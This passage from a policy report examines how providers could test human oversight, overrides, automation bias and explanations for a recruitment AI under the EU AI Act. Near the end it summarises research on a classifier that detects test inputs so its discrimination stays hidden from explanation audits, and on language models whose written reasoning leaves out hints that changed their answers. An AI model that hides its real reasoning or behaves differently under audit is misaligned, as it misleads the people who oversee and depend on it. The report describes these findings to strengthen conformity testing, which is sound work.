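| Instructions are clear and comprehensible to deployers | Performance | Trial in which typical readers use the instructions to answer questions or do tasks |
| Purpose, accuracy level and metrics | Information | The entries themselves, and a test report with matching figures |
| Known risks and foreseeable misuse | Information | Comparison with the risk management file |
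| Means of explaining output, and results for specific groups, where the conditions apply | Information | The entries, or a reasoned case for leaving them out |
| Planned changes, hardware, maintenance and logs | Information | The entries themselves |
| **Article 14** | | |
| People can effectively oversee the system | Performance | Seeded-error test with an acceptance criterion |
| Measures are commensurate with risk, autonomy and context | Process | Records of how the provider matched measures to risks |
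| Measures built into the system | Design | Inspection and a functional test |
| Measures for the deployer to carry out | Information | Instructions that describe them, plus a trial if the provider relies on their effect |
| Overseers understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Performance | Trial with planted anomalies |
| Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Performance, if awareness must show in behaviour | Comparison of how often recruiters follow wrong and right rankings |
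| Overseers correctly interpret the output | Performance | Trial with questions that have known answers |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Design | Functional test of the control, and a trial to see whether recruiters use it when they should |
| Overseers can intervene or stop the system | Design | Functional test showing that the system halts in a safe state |
| Two people verify a remote biometric match | Design, if the software enforces it | Attempt to proceed with only one confirmation |

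Every performance entry depends on a person, and those under Article 14 determine whether anyone uses the controls at the right moment.

### Article 9(8) and thresholds set in advance

Providers arguably must measure oversight whatever the oversight standard requires. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system complies with the requirements in "this Section", which also contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 9(8) requires providers to test before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. Read together, the two paragraphs oblige a provider to test compliance with Article 14 against a metric and a threshold chosen beforehand. A probabilistic threshold suits human performance because even good recruiters miss some errors.

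A weakness of the argument is that Article 9(8) cannot sensibly apply to every requirement in its section of the Act. The section also requires technical documentation, and nobody would set a probabilistic threshold for whether a document exists. Even a provider that accepts that Article 9(8) applies to Article 14 could choose a metric about the software, such as whether the override worked in all of a thousand attempts. This would test one ability, but not whether recruiters can interpret the ranking or notice when it is wrong.

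A narrower argument, which avoids this problem, is that a provider needs evidence that human oversight works once it relies on that oversight to reduce a risk. For example, if the provider's risk file names review by a recruiter as the measure that keeps the tool from unfairly excluding applicants, the provider needs evidence that the review does this. The JRC brief supports this reading, since it says providers are expected to demonstrate the effectiveness of risk measures through testing with suitable metrics and thresholds. A presumption of conformity with Article 14 would not remove this duty, because it comes from Article 9, a separate requirement with its own standard in preparation, prEN 18228.

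Neither argument establishes a number for the threshold, so the provider sets it. A provider could decide in advance that finding two out of ten misranked applicants is enough. That threshold would be "prior defined" but hardly appropriate, and under internal control, nobody outside the company has to review it before the tool goes on sale. Setting the figure in advance does at least stop the provider from lowering it after a bad result, and it gives a market surveillance authority a specific figure to challenge.

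### A verification framework without an oversight test

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden have tried to turn the whole set of duties into checks (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025). They divide the law into 11 high-level requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 verification activities. They label each activity as a control, which looks at processes, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. They also record whether each activity applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

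Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Technical robustness is best covered by tests, which make up five of its seven activities and include stress testing and simulated attacks. All seven activities for human oversight are controls.

Some of these seven controls could easily be tests. The first is to confirm that an operator can take over the system at any time, which an assessor could check by taking it over. The second is to assess whether operators "are able to supervise the AI system and intervene when necessary". This covers nearly all of Article 14 but comes with no procedure, measure or acceptance criterion, so two assessors could both follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same ranking tool. Three others concern consent, user preferences and the option to switch AI functions off, which have little to do with whether a recruiter can catch a mistake. The remaining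 two cover organisational governance and audit trails, and none of the seven mentions automation bias.

Two of the eight activities for transparency are tests. One checks whether the system explains its outputs in a form people can understand, using a recognised technique such as showing how much each input contributed to a score. The other checks for visual displays that highlight the relevant parts of the input. Neither involves asking users what the explanation means, so an assessor could pass a tool that displayed "career continuity: −14" beside an applicant's name even if recruiters did not know how to use it.

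Buscemi and colleagues applied the framework to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. For the override check, they record that engineers and operators can overrule the system's decisions and relabel its data during development, but Article 14 is about oversight while a system is in use. For the supervision check, they record that safety and security engineers verify the system's outputs before these feed into final decisions. They don't report how many wrong outputs the engineers catch.

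The researchers do not present the framework as exhaustive and invite others to extend it. An oversight test could be added without changing its structure. The lack of one matters because the framework is otherwise detailed, even including checks on encryption and dataset version control, and because the researchers drew on scientific literature wherever standards and guidance did not specify a technical procedure. They cite a work on human supervisory control for the supervision check, but they did not develop a test from it.

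## The draft standard on human oversight, clause by clause

DIN's free contents page for prEN 18229-3 gives the title and page number of every clause, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft itself. The scope statement on BSI's enquiry page, which had recorded four comments, lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". Guidance is only advice, so a provider could ignore it and still conform.

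A clause's title gives its subject but not its requirements. A clause titled "Testing for automation bias" could require a trial with a pass mark, or just tell providers in a single sentence to consider a trial. The table below therefore shows the kind of requirement each title most naturally suggests, and the actual clauses may differ.

| Clauses | Subject | Likely kind | What would make it a performance requirement |
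|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Risk scenarios, reaction timeframe, choice of measures, overload | Process | Overseers must react within the timeframe in a trial |
| 5.3 | Retrospective review, alerts, continuous monitoring | Design and process | Overseers must find a set share of planted faults |
| 5.4 | Measures left to deployers, limits on residual risk | Information and process | The measures must reduce the risk by the amount claimed |
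| 5.5 | Awareness of automation bias, testing for it | Information and process | Overseers must not follow more than a set share of wrong outputs |
| 5.6 | Help with interpreting outputs, training material | Design and information | Overseers must explain outputs correctly |
| 5.7 | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state | Design | Overseers must use the functions when they should |
| 5.8 | Remote biometric identification | Design and process | Reviewers must reject a set share of false matches |
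| 6 | Instructions for use, technical documentation | Information | Readers must complete tasks with the instructions |

The public sample of the logging draft may indicate how the oversight part is worded, because the same working group is responsible for both. In that sample, CEN requires a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically, which is a design requirement. It also sets a process requirement that the provider decide how much traceability the system needs, given its purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. If a harm could be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm. The oversight part may likewise make the strength of each measure depend on the provider's own risk analysis.

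In March 2026, ISS still listed Part 3 as covering both transparency and human oversight. A month earlier, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, had listed the standard's planned topics, including risk management, measures for deployers, and biometric systems. All three are on the current contents page. Testing for automation bias was not on the list. It may have been added later, or VDE may have left it out.

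### Risk scenarios and the time to react

Clause 5.2 starts with identifying risk scenarios. An assessor can check that the provider has listed them and notice if an obvious one is missing, such as a recruiter never scrolling past the first page of the ranking.

The next title, "Reaction timeframe", is more promising for testing. There is often some time between the first sign of a problem and the harm. Suppose the ranking tool emails rejections at 18:00 every day and raises an alert at 17:30 if the day's ranking looks wrong. The recruiter then has thirty minutes to see the alert, understand it and stop the emails. If the typical recruiter in a trial needs forty-five minutes, the alert comes too late. The time limit follows from the risk, whereas most tests of oversight need somebody to choose a pass mark. The standard would still have to set the share of recruiters who must meet the limit.

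The scenarios should come from the provider's risk management, the subject of prEN 18228. *AI Risk Management*, iTeh Standards' public sample of that draft, shows that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider that follows both drafts could therefore still decide for itself how many good applicants the tool may lose.

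The risk draft's definitions allow a trial with people but do not require one. Verification needs objective evidence, which can come from testing or from reviewing documents. Testing under real-world conditions can include a usability study. The draft's examples of test items are a software component, a system, a requirements document, a design specification and a user guide, so in a trial with recruiters the test item would be the system.

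The sample also lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although that part now covers only logging. Editors can easily correct this, but if they don't, the risk standard will refer providers to the logging clauses instead of the oversight clauses. In Germany, people had less than four weeks to comment on the two drafts side by side, because the enquiry on oversight closed on 7 October and the one on risk management ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

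### When nobody can intervene in time

Clause 5.2.4 is titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Some systems act too fast for people to intervene. For example, software that disconnects a failing part of an electricity grid may have a fraction of a second to act, too little for an operator to read a warning.

The Act partly allows for this. Providers must build oversight measures into a system only "when technically feasible", and must enable overseers to intervene only "as appropriate and proportionate". But the basic duty in Article 14, to design systems that people can effectively oversee, has no exception for feasibility. A provider might be excused from letting a person stop each action, but it would still need some other form of oversight.

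People can set limits in advance, review what the system has done, and shut it down before it acts again. VDE writes that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. An assessor can test such a constraint by trying to make the system break it. The test is good evidence of whether the constraint holds, but it does not replace a person's judgement about a case that nobody foresaw.

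The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. An exception for cases where such oversight is infeasible therefore removes a good deal of protection, and the standard should make that exception hard to claim.

Providers often choose how fast their systems act. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on its own, could read a job application, reject it and email the applicant within seconds, before anyone could intervene. The provider could allow time for intervention by holding every rejection for a day. If the clause exempted systems from real-time oversight simply because they act quickly, providers could avoid that oversight by making their products faster. A better clause would require the provider to show that the task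 itself requires speed, as managing an electricity grid does but recruitment does not.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, is stricter in its non-binding guide to human oversight. It recommends that a person normally validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the system takes many. It advises against systems that act first and leave a person to reverse the action later, because the damage to fundamental rights may be hard to undo. Whatever the level of autonomy, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it.

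### Review, alerts and monitoring

Clause 5.3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly sorts interventions by whether they happen on a schedule, when a condition is met, or in real time. Recruiters using the ranking tool could read a sample of rejected applications every Friday, respond when the tool flags an unusual ranking, or watch the list as it changes.

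The stage at which recruiters review the system's output also matters. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides questions for checking recruitment systems against the Act, including whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. A recruiter who sees only a final shortlist of twenty cannot notice that an early filter removed everyone with a foreign degree. An assessor can determine from the system's design when oversight takes place, without running a trial.

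Alerts are the easiest of the three measures to test. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider treats a minority group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. An assessor could load a batch in which the tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the alert should appear. If the tool instead selects 34% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 85% and the alert should not appear.

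It is much harder to say what the recruiter should do next. Selecting three of ten women and four of ten men, for example, would produce the 75% figure. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the employer may still judge the selection fair, and that the provider's threshold does not determine what EU non-discrimination law requires. An assessor can therefore test whether the recruiter sees the alert, but often has no correct answer to compare the recruiter's decision with. Testing the decision itself works better when the tool has made a clear mistake, such as overlooking a qualification the job requires.

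According to the contents page, the section on retrospective review is about two pages long, longer than the section on either of the other measures. AESIA's warning also applies to retrospective review. A reviewer checking the Friday sample may find a wrongly rejected applicant, but by then the employer may have filled the post.

### What the provider can leave to the deployer

Clause 5.4 covers measures that deployers carry out, and one of its titles is "Limitations on residual risk". In the risk management draft, residual risk is the risk that remains once the provider's measures are in place.

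Suppose the tool wrongly screens out six in every hundred qualified applicants. The provider tells employers to read a sample of rejected files, estimates that this will correct half of the errors, and records a residual risk of three in a hundred. An assessor can confirm that the instructions describe the sampling and that the arithmetic is correct. But the residual risk rests on the estimate of one half, which depends on recruiters who have not yet used the tool. If an employer never reads the sample, six in a hundred qualified applicants will still be wrongly rejected.

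A strict version of clause 5.4.2 could stop providers from relying on a deployer's measure unless a trial had shown how well it works. It could also require the risk to be acceptable even if the deployer did nothing, which an assessor could check without any recruiters. The clause's title would fit either rule or much weaker ones.

### A test of the override function

Clause 5.7 has separate titles for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The Act does not define the first three, but the differences are clear enough in the ranking tool. A recruiter disregards the ranking by deciding without it. The recruiter overrides it by changing a proposed rejection into an invitation before the rejection takes effect, and reverses it by undoing a rejection that has already gone out.

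The following test of the override function is an illustration and does not come from the draft. It covers the tool as the provider intends to sell it, including the part that sends emails. The tester uses an ordinary recruiter's account, because an administrator may be able to make changes that a recruiter cannot.

1. The tester loads 400 invented applications into a copy of the tool, which ranks them and proposes to reject most of them.
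2. The tester picks 300 of the proposed rejections at random and changes each to an invitation. Fifty of these changes take place in normal use and fifty in each of five harder conditions: during an update of the ranking, under heavy load, with the same file open on a second recruiter's screen, just after a lost connection, and in the last minute before the emails go out.
3. The tester adds new applications so that the tool ranks everyone again, and then lets it send the emails.

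The measure is the share of the 300 overrides that take full effect. An override takes full effect only if the applicant receives an invitation and no rejection, the change is still in place after the new ranking, and the log contains both the tool's proposal and the recruiter's decision. AESIA also recommends recording both.

To pass, the tool must carry out all 300 overrides. After a single failure, the provider has to find the cause, fix it and repeat the whole test. If failures were random, a function that failed one time in a hundred would have about a 5% chance of passing. The test is less likely to catch a fault that occurs in only one condition, because only fifty of the attempts could reveal it. A fault that occurred one time in twenty after a lost connection would go undetected about 8% of the time. A provider can automate the test, so running thousands of attempts would cost little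 more.

The disregard and reverse functions need their own tests. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to find gaps in compliance with the Act, reports a gap unless a system provides all three functions independently and within the operational response time. Reversing is the hardest of the three for the ranking tool, because software cannot take back an email that the applicant has read. The test would have to define what counts as a reversal, for example that the applicant re-enters the process, receives a correction and can still get an interview.

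*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, draws on a safety standard for industrial robots for its requirements on the safe state. Where safety needs are high, the stop function must take priority over all other functions and stay active until someone explicitly confirms a reset. An assessor can test these properties. A ranking tool has no moving parts, so its provider would first have to define a safe state. A sensible definition is that no more emails go out, no applications are lost, and recruiters can still open every file.

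### Having an override and using it

A perfect test score proves that the override works under the six conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) would call this causal power, the ability to change what happens. Its other conditions for effective oversight include epistemic access, which means knowing enough to make an informed decision, and fitting intentions. The test covers neither, because the tester already knows which applicants to move. A recruiter has to notice that the applicant ranked 300th should be near the top, and want to correct the ranking.

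*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, argues that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override, and that "a regulator can verify it no better than a client can". The second claim is too strong for the override function, which a regulator with a copy of the software can test in an afternoon. It is much closer to the truth for the recruiter, who may pay close attention during an inspection but not a week later.

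People may also avoid using a working control because it is disruptive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop if it causes an expensive interruption and a slow restart. It proposes an intervention button that pauses the automation briefly and lets it resume at once. For the ranking tool, this could mean holding the emails for one post while the rest of the system keeps running.

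An assessor can check for some of these obstacles without recruiting test participants. If accepting the tool's proposal takes one click and overriding it takes six clicks and a written justification, the design encourages recruiters to accept. A standard could require that overriding take no more steps than accepting, which would be a design requirement with a clear pass rule. This would remove one deterrent to overriding, though a recruiter who never opened the file would still have no reason to override.

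### Automation bias: awareness or results

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but it sets no maximum level of bias. VDE's summary of the article lists "prevention of automation bias", which demands more than the Act does. A recruiter could explain automation bias correctly in a training quiz and still invite the top ten candidates without reading their files.

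Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find little in its legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. They also find that the party responsible for dealing with the bias does not control all of its causes. Article 14 puts the duty only on the provider, which controls the design of the screen and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, training and accountability can also contribute, and the employer controls the workload and much of the training. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers should include making them aware of the bias, which Article 26 does not mention.

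Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and only tell overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that a provider that never checks whether a warning works cannot know whether it has enabled awareness. They therefore reject the defence that a provider only has to enable awareness and is not responsible for what a recruiter thinks. They also read the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely.

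The first part of their argument is convincing, but the second is harder to reconcile with the text, since the legislator could have required providers to reduce the bias and chose a weaker verb. A standard could still include a test without settling the dispute, because behaviour is the best available evidence of any awareness that has a practical effect.

Laux and Ruschemeier are pessimistic about proving automation bias in court. One bad decision does not prove it, because a recruiter can miss a good applicant for many reasons. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs that the overseer was not paying attention. Most of these problems are smaller before a system is sold, because in a seeded-error test the tester knows the answers and many recruiters review the same files.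 This is a good reason to test during conformity assessment rather than wait for a lawsuit.

They propose that the standard refer to the current "state of research" on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Ideally, they would have every oversight arrangement tested empirically, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost of testing for every high-risk system. Instead, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. This would improve on a warning banner, but it would still be a process requirement, and a provider could tick every item without learning how recruiters behave.

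The proposal also goes further than the "state of the art" in the Commission's request. The risk management draft defines that term much as the request does. A committee that used this definition for oversight could leave out much of what Laux and Ruschemeier want to include.

The draft's clause on testing for automation bias and the next group of clauses, on interpreting outputs, both start on page 21, so the testing clause must take up less than a page. That is enough space to set a pass rule or tell the provider to choose its own, but too little for a detailed protocol with tasks, sample sizes and pass marks for different kinds of system. The clause could still refer to a method published elsewhere. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject correct outputs, which is another reason for a pass rule to count both wrong outputs that people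 accept and correct ones that they reject.

Data protection law may cover some cases that the standard misses. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it decisively. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and the deployer have both met their oversight duties under the AI Act. An employer whose recruiters always follow the tool's ranking could therefore break data protection law even if the tool conforms to the oversight standard.

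### Spain's forced-error mode and the international guidance

AESIA's guide has the most concrete proposal for testing automation bias. The provider builds a "forced error" mode into the system that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether its staff notice them. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the mistake, mark it as an error and enter the correct dose. The mode works only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could harm a patient.

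As a design requirement, this would be easy to check. An assessor could switch the mode on, confirm that it produces the intended errors, and try to activate it in the live system. The mode would also let each employer test its own recruiters under its own workload, which no assessment before sale can do. Recruiters in a test environment would probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would tend to overstate their normal performance.

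But AESIA sets no pass mark. In its list of documents for the forced-error mode, AESIA asks the provider for manuals that describe the function but asks no one for the results. The deployer runs the test after obtaining the system, too late for the result to count in the provider's conformity assessment. A provider could follow the guide exactly without learning how many errors overseers catch. A European standard could fix this by requiring the provider to run the mode with representative overseers before sale and to meet an acceptance criterion.

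ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard still in draft, will be less useful for conformity assessment. Its title describes it as "guidance", which gives an assessor no requirements on which to pass or fail a system, though it may help a provider choose oversight measures. According to ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), it applies to all types of organisation and to the whole life of an AI system, and extends an earlier ISO/IEC specification on how to keep AI systems controllable. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the comment period.

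### Documentation and the biometric clauses

Clause 5.6 covers training material and help with interpreting outputs for the "designated person", the draft's term for the overseer. Clause 6 covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation. An assessor can easily confirm that the material exists and matches the product. The Act also requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures, as VDE notes, so a provider has to explain why it thinks they are adequate. An assessor should find the results of any trial there, but if the provider hasn't run one, that section may contain only an argument.

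The clauses on remote biometric identification can be stricter because the Act requires two people to confirm a match. One is titled "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", and an obvious test is to try to act on a match that only one person has confirmed. Another covers the reviewers' independence, and an assessor could check whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer before giving their own. The draft also includes a clause on reviewers' competence. The Commission's checklist rules out requirements on an operator's competence, but there is good reason for this clause because the Act expressly requires competent reviewers for these systems. Software that enforces two confirmations still cannot ensure that either reviewer looks carefully at the face.

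## Testing instructions for use and the interpretability of outputs

An assessor can use a checklist to see whether the ranking tool's instructions for use contain everything on Article 13's list. Checking whether the information is correct requires the provider's test data, and checking whether recruiters can understand it and act on it requires testing the instructions with recruiters.

Even the checklist takes some judgement because Article 13 makes some entries conditional. In the European Commission's text of the article, for example, the provider must give specifications for the input data only "when appropriate". If the instructions do not list the languages the tool can read, the assessor has to decide whether that is a gap.

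### What the transparency standards cover

CEN and CENELEC have published the scope of prEN 18229-2, the draft standard on transparency, but none of its clauses. According to the CEN/CENELEC listing, it will contain both requirements and guidance, like the draft on human oversight, so it is impossible to say yet whether it will require anyone to test instructions on readers. An ISS entry shows that the number prEN 18229-2 previously belonged to a draft on accuracy and robustness, on which comments closed on 6 January 2026, so older commentary under that number concerns a different document.

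VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described the standard as a draft on 3 November 2026. VDE defines transparency, following an ISO/IEC technical report, as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". An assessor could easily test for this, but the result would be of little use to a recruiter. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) points out that a large language model is completely specified by its billions of numerical parameters, but knowing them does little to help anyone understand its outputs.

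ISO/IEC 12792, a related international standard, is finished. The British listing for ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence (AI). Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) dates it to 13 November 2025. It is also a European standard, and DIN's *Informationstechnologie* (2026) is the German edition. But it has not been cited in the Official Journal, so complying with it gives no presumption of conformity.

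The standard is a taxonomy of the information that people might need about an AI system. The 2024 draft, which iTeh Standards sampled, sorts this information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the model inside it, and the datasets. The system-level headings include functional limitations, precluded uses, human factors and comparison with alternative systems. According to its published scope, the standard describes what each element means and why it matters to different groups. The scope does not mention a minimum accuracy or a test of whether readers understand the information. A provider could use the heading "functional limitations" correctly even if recruiters could not understand the text under it.

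Shared headings do help an employer compare two ranking tools, because both providers report the same things in the same order. Schnurr makes a similar case for agreed metrics and suggests building the instructions on model cards, which are short standardised summaries of what a model does and how well. DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026), a German specification, instead organises the subject around eight questions, including what information is needed, why, and who should receive it, and works through Article 13 as an example. A comprehension test also has to start by identifying who receives the information.

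### Checking a stated accuracy of 95%

Suppose the ranking tool's instructions state that it "identifies suitable applicants with 95% accuracy". In this invented example, the figure comes from a test on 4,000 past applications. Experienced recruiters had read every application and judged 400 applicants suitable, and the provider compared their judgements with the tool's "high fit" label.

| | Labelled "high fit" | Not labelled | Total |
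|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Not suitable | 120 | 3,480 | 3,600 |
| Total | 440 | 3,560 | 4,000 |

The tool was right about 3,800 of the 4,000 applicants, or 95%. An assessor with the test data can confirm the arithmetic, run the version on sale on the same files, and check that none of them were used to train the tool. The assessor should also check how the recruiters decided who was suitable. If they had seen the tool's scores first, the 95% figure would partly measure their agreement with the tool.

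The figure is correct but not very informative, because a tool that labelled nobody "high fit" would still reach 90% by being right about all 3,600 unsuitable applicants. An employer would learn more from two other figures in the same table. The tool found 320 of the 400 suitable applicants (80%), and 320 of its 440 "high fit" labels were right (73%).

Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that "can be expected", and the two can differ. For example, an employer's posts might attract many more unsuitable applicants, so that only 2% are suitable instead of 10%. If the tool makes errors at the same rates, then among 4,000 applications it will find 64 of the 80 suitable applicants and wrongly label about 131 others. Only a third of its "high fit" labels will be right, yet its overall accuracy will rise to 96%. The provider ought to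 warn employers about this to meet its duty on foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. An assessor can calculate the effect from the table without running the tool.

The test data may also reveal a limit that the instructions leave out. Suppose 25 of the 400 suitable applicants had a career break and the tool found 15 of them (60%), compared with 305 of the other 375 (81%). With only 25 people, the true rate for applicants with career breaks could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The provider could argue that the sample is too small to report, but it would be better to test more of these applicants than to leave them out of the instructions.

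A reader also needs something to compare the figures with. Schnurr proposes that a system's accuracy should normally at least match the average person's at the same task, or that of an existing technical system if it is better and in common use. A tool that finds 80% of suitable applicants is a modest improvement if recruiters who read all the files themselves usually find 75%, but it isn't worth buying if they usually find 95%.

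### Testing whether recruiters understand the instructions

The tool misses eight of the 40 suitable applicants, but a recruiter who knows only that it is 95% accurate might reasonably expect it to miss 5% of them, or two. The provider could rewrite the passage like this: "Out of 400 applications, about 40 are likely to be from suitable applicants. The tool will label about 32 of them 'high fit' and miss about 8. It will also label about 12 unsuitable applicants 'high fit'. It may miss suitable applicants with career breaks about twice as often as those without."

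This looks clearer, but confirming that requires testing it with readers. Formulas that score a text by the length of its words and sentences are inexpensive and reproducible, but they would give a high score to an unclear statement such as "The tool is 95% accurate."

In a comprehension test, recruiters who have never seen the tool get the complete instructions and answer questions about them. The questions should require recruiters to apply the information, because a reader can copy a number from the instructions without understanding it.

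| Question | Correct answer | Likely result of a mistake at work |
|---|---|---|
| Forty of your 400 applicants are suitable. About how many will the tool fail to label "high fit"? | Eight | The recruiter never looks below the top of the list |
| The tool labels 44 people "high fit". Can you invite them all without reading their files? | No, about 12 are unsuitable | Unsuitable applicants take up interview places |
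| An applicant is returning after four years caring for a parent and has no label. What do you do? | Read the file | The employer loses good applicants with career breaks |
| Does a score of 82 mean an 82% chance of doing the job well? | No, it measures similarity to people hired before | The recruiter treats the score as a forecast |
| Half your applicants write in Polish, and the provider tested the tool only in English and German. What now? | Do not use the tool for the Polish applications | The ranking is unreliable for half the applicants |

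The provider has to set the correct answers and the pass rate before the test. EU law on medicines offers a model for this. Directive 2001/83/EC requires the leaflet in a medicine's packaging to reflect consultations with target groups of patients, and the Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes how to test the leaflet. Nine in ten participants should be able to find a piece of information, and nine in ten of those should show that they understand it. With the guideline's 20 participants, that is about 16 correct answers to each question.

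Applied to the ranking tool, the 16-out-of-20 rule would reject most bad instructions. If only 60% of all recruiters could answer a question correctly, the instructions would have about a 5% chance of passing on that question. But the rule would also reject decent instructions fairly often. If 80% of recruiters could answer correctly, the instructions would still fail more than a third of the time. An unlucky failure does little harm, because the provider can revise the text and test it again on new readers. The provider should have to report every round, though, because if it keeps repeating the test, it will eventually pass by chance.

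The choice of readers matters at least as much as the pass rate. VDE says the instructions must be tailored to the competence and needs of deployers. A provider that sells to both multinationals and thirty-person firms should therefore test readers from both and apply the pass rate to each group separately. Otherwise the multinational's analysts could bring the combined result up to the pass rate even if the small firm's HR employee misunderstood everything.

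Article 13 is also a good guide to what to test. It requires a type and degree of transparency that lets providers and deployers meet their obligations under the Act. Deployers have to monitor the system, so a test could give recruiters a month of the tool's results in which nobody over fifty has received a "high fit" label. The test would check whether they can use the instructions to notice the problem and work out whom to tell, which is closer to acting on information than answering a quiz is.

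A pass would show that typical recruiters can understand the instructions when asked to read them, but not that they will read them at work. The result also applies only to the text that the provider tested. Schnurr wants providers to keep updating their instructions with what deployers report after the sale. This would make the instructions more accurate, but a provider that adds a warning every month could end up with instructions much harder to follow than the ones that passed.

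### What counts as interpreting an output

A recruiter can interpret a score correctly without knowing how the tool calculated it. It may be enough to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong. Schnurr distinguishes this general understanding of a system from understanding why it produced a particular output, such as why an applicant scored 62.

A provider can offer the second kind of understanding in two main ways. It can use a model simple enough for people to read directly, such as a short decision tree, though Schnurr notes that simpler models often predict less accurately. Or it can keep a complex model and apply a separate method afterwards that estimates how much each input contributed to the score. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques as a means of meeting several parts of Article 13, including the general duty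 in its first paragraph. But a system can include such a technique and still produce explanations that are wrong, useless or both.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. It is useful if it helps people do a task better, such as predicting the tool's output or noticing its mistakes. An assessor can test faithfulness with the software alone, but needs people to test usefulness.

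### A deletion test for faithfulness

Suppose the ranking tool gives an applicant a score of 62 and displays "career continuity: −14" as the most important factor. If the explanation is faithful, the score should be about 76 without the gap in the applicant's career. An assessor could check this with a deletion test, which removes the factor and runs the tool again.

1. The tester takes 200 applications and records each score and the factor that the explanation puts first.
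2. The tester neutralises that factor and leaves everything else alone as far as possible. For this applicant, the tester fills the two-year gap with a job like the ones before and after it. The tool then scores the changed application.
3. Going back to the original application, the tester neutralises another factor, picked at random from the rest of the explanation, and has the tool score that version as well.
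4. The tester compares how far the score moved each time.

If filling the gap raises the score to 75, the explanation was about right. If the score only reaches 63, the gap had little effect, and a recruiter who made allowances for it would be correcting for the wrong factor. The acceptance criterion could require that, in at least 180 of the 200 applications, changing the factor listed first moves the score in the direction shown and by more than changing the random factor does.

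It is hard to change only one thing in a CV at a time. Filling the gap also gives the applicant two more years of experience, which may account for some of the increase. Deleting the dates could produce a CV unlike any in the model's training data, so its score may reveal little about how the model scores real CVs. Testers can reduce the problem by having recruiters write realistic variants, but this makes the test slower and less uniform.

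A dishonest provider could exploit the same weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular methods that explain a model by altering its inputs and observing its outputs. They built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but relied on harmless factors when it detected artificial inputs, so the explanations pointed to those factors. A provider could fool a crude deletion test in the same way, which is another reason to use realistic variants and keep them secret until the test.

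Explanations written in ordinary language need a similar test, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would suit a recruitment tool. A tester could change only the name of an applicant's university and look for cases where the ranking changes but the written explanation mentions only "communication skills".

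### Whether explanations help people

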